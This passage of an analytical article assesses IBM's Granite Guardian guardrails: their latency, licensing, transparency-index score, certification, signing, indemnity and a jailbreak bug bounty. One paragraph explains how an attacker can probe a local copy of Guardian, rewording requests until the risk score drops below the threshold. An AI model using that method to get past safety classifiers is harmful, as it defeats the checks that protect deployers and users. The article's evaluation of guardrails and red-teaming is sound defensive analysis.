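They also measured how long each check took. Guardrails with 8 or 12 billion parameters typically took 63 to 243 milliseconds, while their own model, with 0.6 billion, took 14. Granite Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion parameters, so it may well fall in the same range on similar hardware, but its thinking mode would take longer because the model has to write its reasoning first.

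A single check of that length is hard to notice. But each definition needs its own question. A RAG chatbot might check the prompt for harm and jailbreaks, the passage for relevance, and the answer for harm, groundedness and relevance. At 100 milliseconds each, those six checks would add 0.6 seconds if run in a row, or less if some ran in parallel.

IBM Research recommends the main Guardian models for monitoring, assessment and spot-checking, where moderate delay and cost are acceptable. For faster screening, IBM offers a model with only 38 million parameters. It detects hate, abuse and profanity, but it can't check an answer against a document or catch an agent's mistakes, such as confusing two cities named Cambridge.

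## How do open guardrails fit IBM's case that its AI can be trusted?

Soule usually begins her case for Granite with cost and size, but she doesn't think efficiency is enough to make generative AI practical. When Benson asked on Practical AI how IBM had arrived at Granite Guardian, Soule described what else customers needed: "We need trust. We need safety." IBM built guardrails to meet those needs and publishes them for free. A company can download Guardian, read how IBM made it and run it alongside any main model. IBM presents this freedom as a reason to trust the rest of its AI.

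### Why IBM gives the models away

Soule told Benson that IBM chose to publish Granite's weights partly because it considered open-source AI a "far more responsible environment" for developing the technology. Most of her reasons were about quality and business. IBM owns Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, and she said its products were stronger when outsiders helped to build them. She told RedMonk that open development also brings in a diversity of thought that closed laboratories lack. These are reasonable arguments that openness improves software, but it makes AI safer only if some of those outsiders look for dangerous faults and IBM fixes what they find.

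IBM releases Granite and Granite Guardian under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Meta and Google wrote their own licences for their Llama and Gemma models. Soule acknowledged that a developer might want a special licence for the particular risks of language models, but IBM preferred one that customers already understood. As a result, the rules for using a model depend on how someone gets it. IBM's terms for watsonx, its paid AI platform, forbid using the models for mass surveillance or to make malware. A person who downloads Granite gets a guide to responsible use, but the licence forbids neither of these uses.

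At the launch of Granite 3.0, Soule called the licence the most exciting announcement of the week. In the transcript in Learning Library's *Granite 3.0 Launch at IBM Tech Exchange*, she said customers could train the models on their own data and IBM would make no claim to the result. A bank could therefore train Guardian on the vocabulary of its own fraud cases and keep that version private.

IBM offers Guardian even to companies that use a competitor's model, such as OpenAI's customers. This gives IBM a way into companies that would never have chosen Granite, though it also makes Granite easier to replace.

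### Knowing what went into the model

Soule has also said that customers should understand what a model was trained on before they add their own data. A company that fine-tunes Granite on its contracts is building on the data IBM used to train it. If that data included pirated books, the company could inherit a legal problem it had no way of detecting.

In its answers published as Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names its largest public training datasets and the four suppliers it licenses data from, and estimates that 40% of its documents concern finance and business. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* adds that staff can trace the exact documents used in training. In *IBM Granite 3.2 Ups the Ante*, analysts at theCUBE Research judged that this disclosure sets IBM apart from many competitors, although they wrote after a private briefing from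 IBM.

A customer can therefore check the list of sources but not everything on it. IBM doesn't distribute the full training data because some of the data licences restrict that, and some datasets IBM assembled are not public. Outside IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, only an auditing firm, Schellman, had direct access. Nobody can work out from a list of datasets how often the finished model will invent a leave policy.

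### A score of 95 for disclosure

The main outside evidence for IBM's openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. Soule explained it in May 2024 on Mixture of Experts, where Hwang said she had just been working on it closely. She describes 100 questions in the transcript, Learning Library's *Voice Rights, Transparency Index, Watsonx*, about where a developer's data came from, how the developer tested its model for risks, and what rules it sets for use.

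In the December 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and came first among 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that is 23 points ahead of the next company and the highest score in the index's three editions. IBM's score rose, although *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40. The researchers had changed the questions and raised the standard for some answers, so the lower average doesn't mean that companies disclosed that much less.

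Companies earn points for disclosure, even if they disclose that they do nothing. IBM earned one for stating that it has no method of detecting text written by Granite, and another for confirming that it doesn't work with governments to evaluate the models after release. It told the researchers that it hadn't measured Granite's risks before safety training, because the tests can't be run on the model before that training. IBM gave this answer, word for word, to two consecutive questions and earned a point only on the first.

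Granite Guardian helped IBM earn three of the 95 points, on questions about protecting IBM's own products, outside developers and large customers. On the question about IBM's own products, the researchers' whole comment was "Granite Guardian suffices". They checked that IBM offers and describes a safeguard, so a much less accurate guardrail would have earned the same points.

IBM lost five points. One was for not reporting how much Granite's training data overlaps with the tests used to measure its abilities, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Another was for not publishing how often IBM enforces its acceptable use rules.

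The answers are more useful to a customer than the total. They show, for example, that IBM holds back a Granite release if its average score falls below 0.8 on AttaQ, a safety test. Granite 3.0's 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.85. IBM wrote the test, set the threshold and reported the result, but it also published the prompts so that others can repeat the test. The answers also show that IBM gives some public leaderboards early access to a model and can then decide not to publish the result, which is a reason to be more careful with any leaderboard position IBM advertises.

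While discussing ChatGPT's voice in the May 2024 episode, Soule made the related point that developers should make a model's uncertainty visible, as error bars do on a chart, because users have good reason to be sceptical of what it tells them. A single score of 95 on a marketing page doesn't show how uncertain the score is. The discussion also covered the worry that commercial buyers would push for a shorter, narrower index, which would lose much of the detail that makes this one worth reading.

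Open weights don't guarantee this sort of disclosure. The five companies in the index that publish their weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

### A certificate for the management system

When IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, it announced that Granite was the first open family of language models certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. Schellman carried out the audit. In a statement quoted by Crouse (2025) in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, was slightly more cautious, calling IBM "one of the first" open-source model providers to be certified.

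An auditor can confirm that IBM has a procedure for testing a model against jailbreaks, and that someone is responsible for acting on the results, without establishing how many jailbreaks work. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* correctly describes the management system as certified. Soule said less precisely in the RedMonk interview that the models were "all ISO 42001 certified".

Soule told IBM's news site that she hoped the certificate would let enterprises trust that "the same guarantees IBM puts into its products" also applied to its open models. The certificate can support part of that hope, because it gives buyers who can't inspect IBM's development process evidence that an outside firm has inspected it.

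Soule and Bergmann go further in their announcement. After reporting the certificate, they assure organisations that they can build confidently with Granite 4.0 "even in high-stakes contexts". Yet under the watsonx terms that IBM gave Stanford in 2025, the service is not intended for uses that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring staff or deciding who gets credit. "High-stakes" and "high-risk" don't cover exactly the same uses, but a bank or an HR department should read the terms before relying on the announcement.

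### Signatures and legal protection

IBM also signs the Granite 4.0 models cryptographically. Signing software computes a short fingerprint from a model's files and attaches IBM's digital signature to it. The customer's software recomputes the fingerprint from the downloaded copy, and the check fails if anyone has altered the files. This protects against a danger of open distribution, that a stranger could post a tampered model under IBM's name.

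A valid signature shows where the files came from and that they are intact. A model that hallucinates will still pass the check if it is the one IBM released. IBM still describes signing as experimental, and its instructions require that nobody has added, removed or changed a file. IBM's signature therefore doesn't cover a version of Granite that a company has fine-tuned, as Soule encourages customers to do, and the company would have to sign that version itself.

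IBM's legal protection is narrower. If a third party claims that text generated by Granite infringes its intellectual property, IBM will cover the customer's liability without a cap, but only if the customer used Granite on watsonx.ai, IBM's paid platform. IBM told Stanford that open-source use doesn't qualify.

The indemnity is also limited to intellectual property claims, and most of the mistakes Guardian looks for are of other kinds. If a chatbot promises an employee 12 weeks of leave that she isn't entitled to, and she sues, the indemnity won't help her employer.

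### Paying people to break Granite

The bug bounty tests the guardrail more directly than any other part of IBM's case. In 2025 IBM hired HackerOne, which organises security researchers to look for weaknesses in its clients' systems, and offered up to $100,000 in total rewards. Researchers invited by HackerOne try to make Granite misbehave while Granite Guardian is switched on. This was a substantial change from IBM's existing programme for reporting security faults, which paid nothing and excluded adversarial attacks on the models.

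IBM said it wanted to test the models as it expects businesses to deploy them, and in its responsible use guide it tells businesses to use guardrails. It saw little value in finding attacks that jailbreak Granite alone but that Guardian already stops. IBM's researchers planned to use the successful attacks to generate new training examples for Granite.

This is sensible, but the results won't apply to a company that downloads Granite and runs it without Guardian. Such a company could be exposed to many attacks outside the bounty's scope.

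When IBM announced the bounty, it said that Granite and Guardian together let only 0.03% of jailbreaks succeed on HarmBench, a public test of attacks on language models. IBM didn't specify which versions it had tested, and developers can prepare for the attacks in a fixed public test. The bounty is a harder test because it pays researchers to invent new attacks. But IBM gives no bounty results in its announcements or on its current trust page, so customers can't tell how many ways past Guardian the researchers found.

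VentureBeat (2025) described the bounty, the signatures and the ISO certificate as clear signals to heads of IT security. The bounty would be a much stronger signal if IBM published how many attempts were made, how many succeeded and how long each weakness took to fix.

### What openness costs and what it buys

The simplest objection to an open guardrail is that nobody has to use it. IBM told Stanford that developers should deploy any language model with guardrails enabled, but it can't make them do so once they have the weights. Even on watsonx, the developer decides whether to configure Guardian. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can filter every request without letting customers turn the filter off.

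An open guardrail can protect a deployer and its users, but it can't protect the public from a deployer who chooses not to run it. An employer that wants to stop its chatbot from insulting staff has good reason to leave Guardian on, while a criminal who downloads Granite to write fraudulent emails will not install it. IBM's partial answer is that Granite models are small and meant for lower-risk work, which limits the harm they can do but doesn't rule it out.

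Openness also helps attackers, who can run their own copy of Guardian and reword a request until its risk score falls low enough to pass, for example from 0.9 to 0.4. Nobody else will see the failed attempts. The operator of a closed filter can hide the score and suspend an account that keeps probing. A company that uses Guardian can make the attacker's copy less useful by fine-tuning its own copy privately or changing the threshold, although an attack developed on the public version may still work.

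Defenders get the same access. The competitors who published Guardian 3.3's high false-alarm rate on provocative text didn't need IBM's permission to test it. A hospital can run Guardian on its own past messages before buying anything from IBM, then adapt it if it flags too many ordinary questions about anatomy. The hospital can also keep those messages on its own machines, whereas it would have to send a guardrail hosted elsewhere a copy of every message to be checked. For a company with confidential records, keeping them in-house may be the best reason to choose an open guardrail, whatever it thinks of IBM.

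This privacy also limits IBM, which told Stanford that it has no access to customers' usage data, even on watsonx. It therefore can't measure how often Guardian fails in real deployments unless customers report the failures. To enforce its rules, it relies partly on customers reporting their own high-risk activity. I think most businesses would accept this trade-off, but it leaves them responsible for monitoring that a hosted service might do for them.

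The vendor also decides which risks come first. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who worked on Guardian, said in the Granite 3.0 discussion transcribed by Learning Library that possible attacks are practically infinite and that his team could only "pick and choose" among them. IBM lists seven risks when it tests Granite itself, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Customers can write their own definitions for Guardian to cover other risks, such as a chatbot giving unlicensed investment advice, but they first have to notice that those risks are missing. The latest version of Guardian follows custom criteria much better than its predecessors did.

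### Trust as a selling point

IBM is open about its commercial interest. IBM Research wrote that the certificate and outside rankings help "back up the sales pitch". In *IBM CEO Krishna*, an August 2026 interview with Millward (2026), chief executive Arvind Krishna made trust part of his own pitch, asking which supplier a customer could count on for the next five to ten years. IBM's AI business was then bringing in more than $4 billion a year in recurring revenue, according to the company's most recent figure.

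Free models can help IBM sell its other products and services. A company that starts by downloading Granite may later pay for watsonx to get the indemnity, or for IBM's consultants to build its system. TheCUBE's analysts thought openness also had drawbacks for IBM, since it makes the models harder to charge for and careful data handling adds expense and delay.

IBM's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, but it can also lead the company to disclose more. The Stanford researchers found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, especially about the data and other resources used to build their models. Business customers have lawyers and auditors who ask about these things, and IBM loses sales if it can't answer.

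That incentive may not last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in one year. If IBM also gave disclosure a lower priority, customers could keep using the versions of Guardian they already have, because the Apache licence is irrevocable, but they would have to find their own way to keep up with new attacks.
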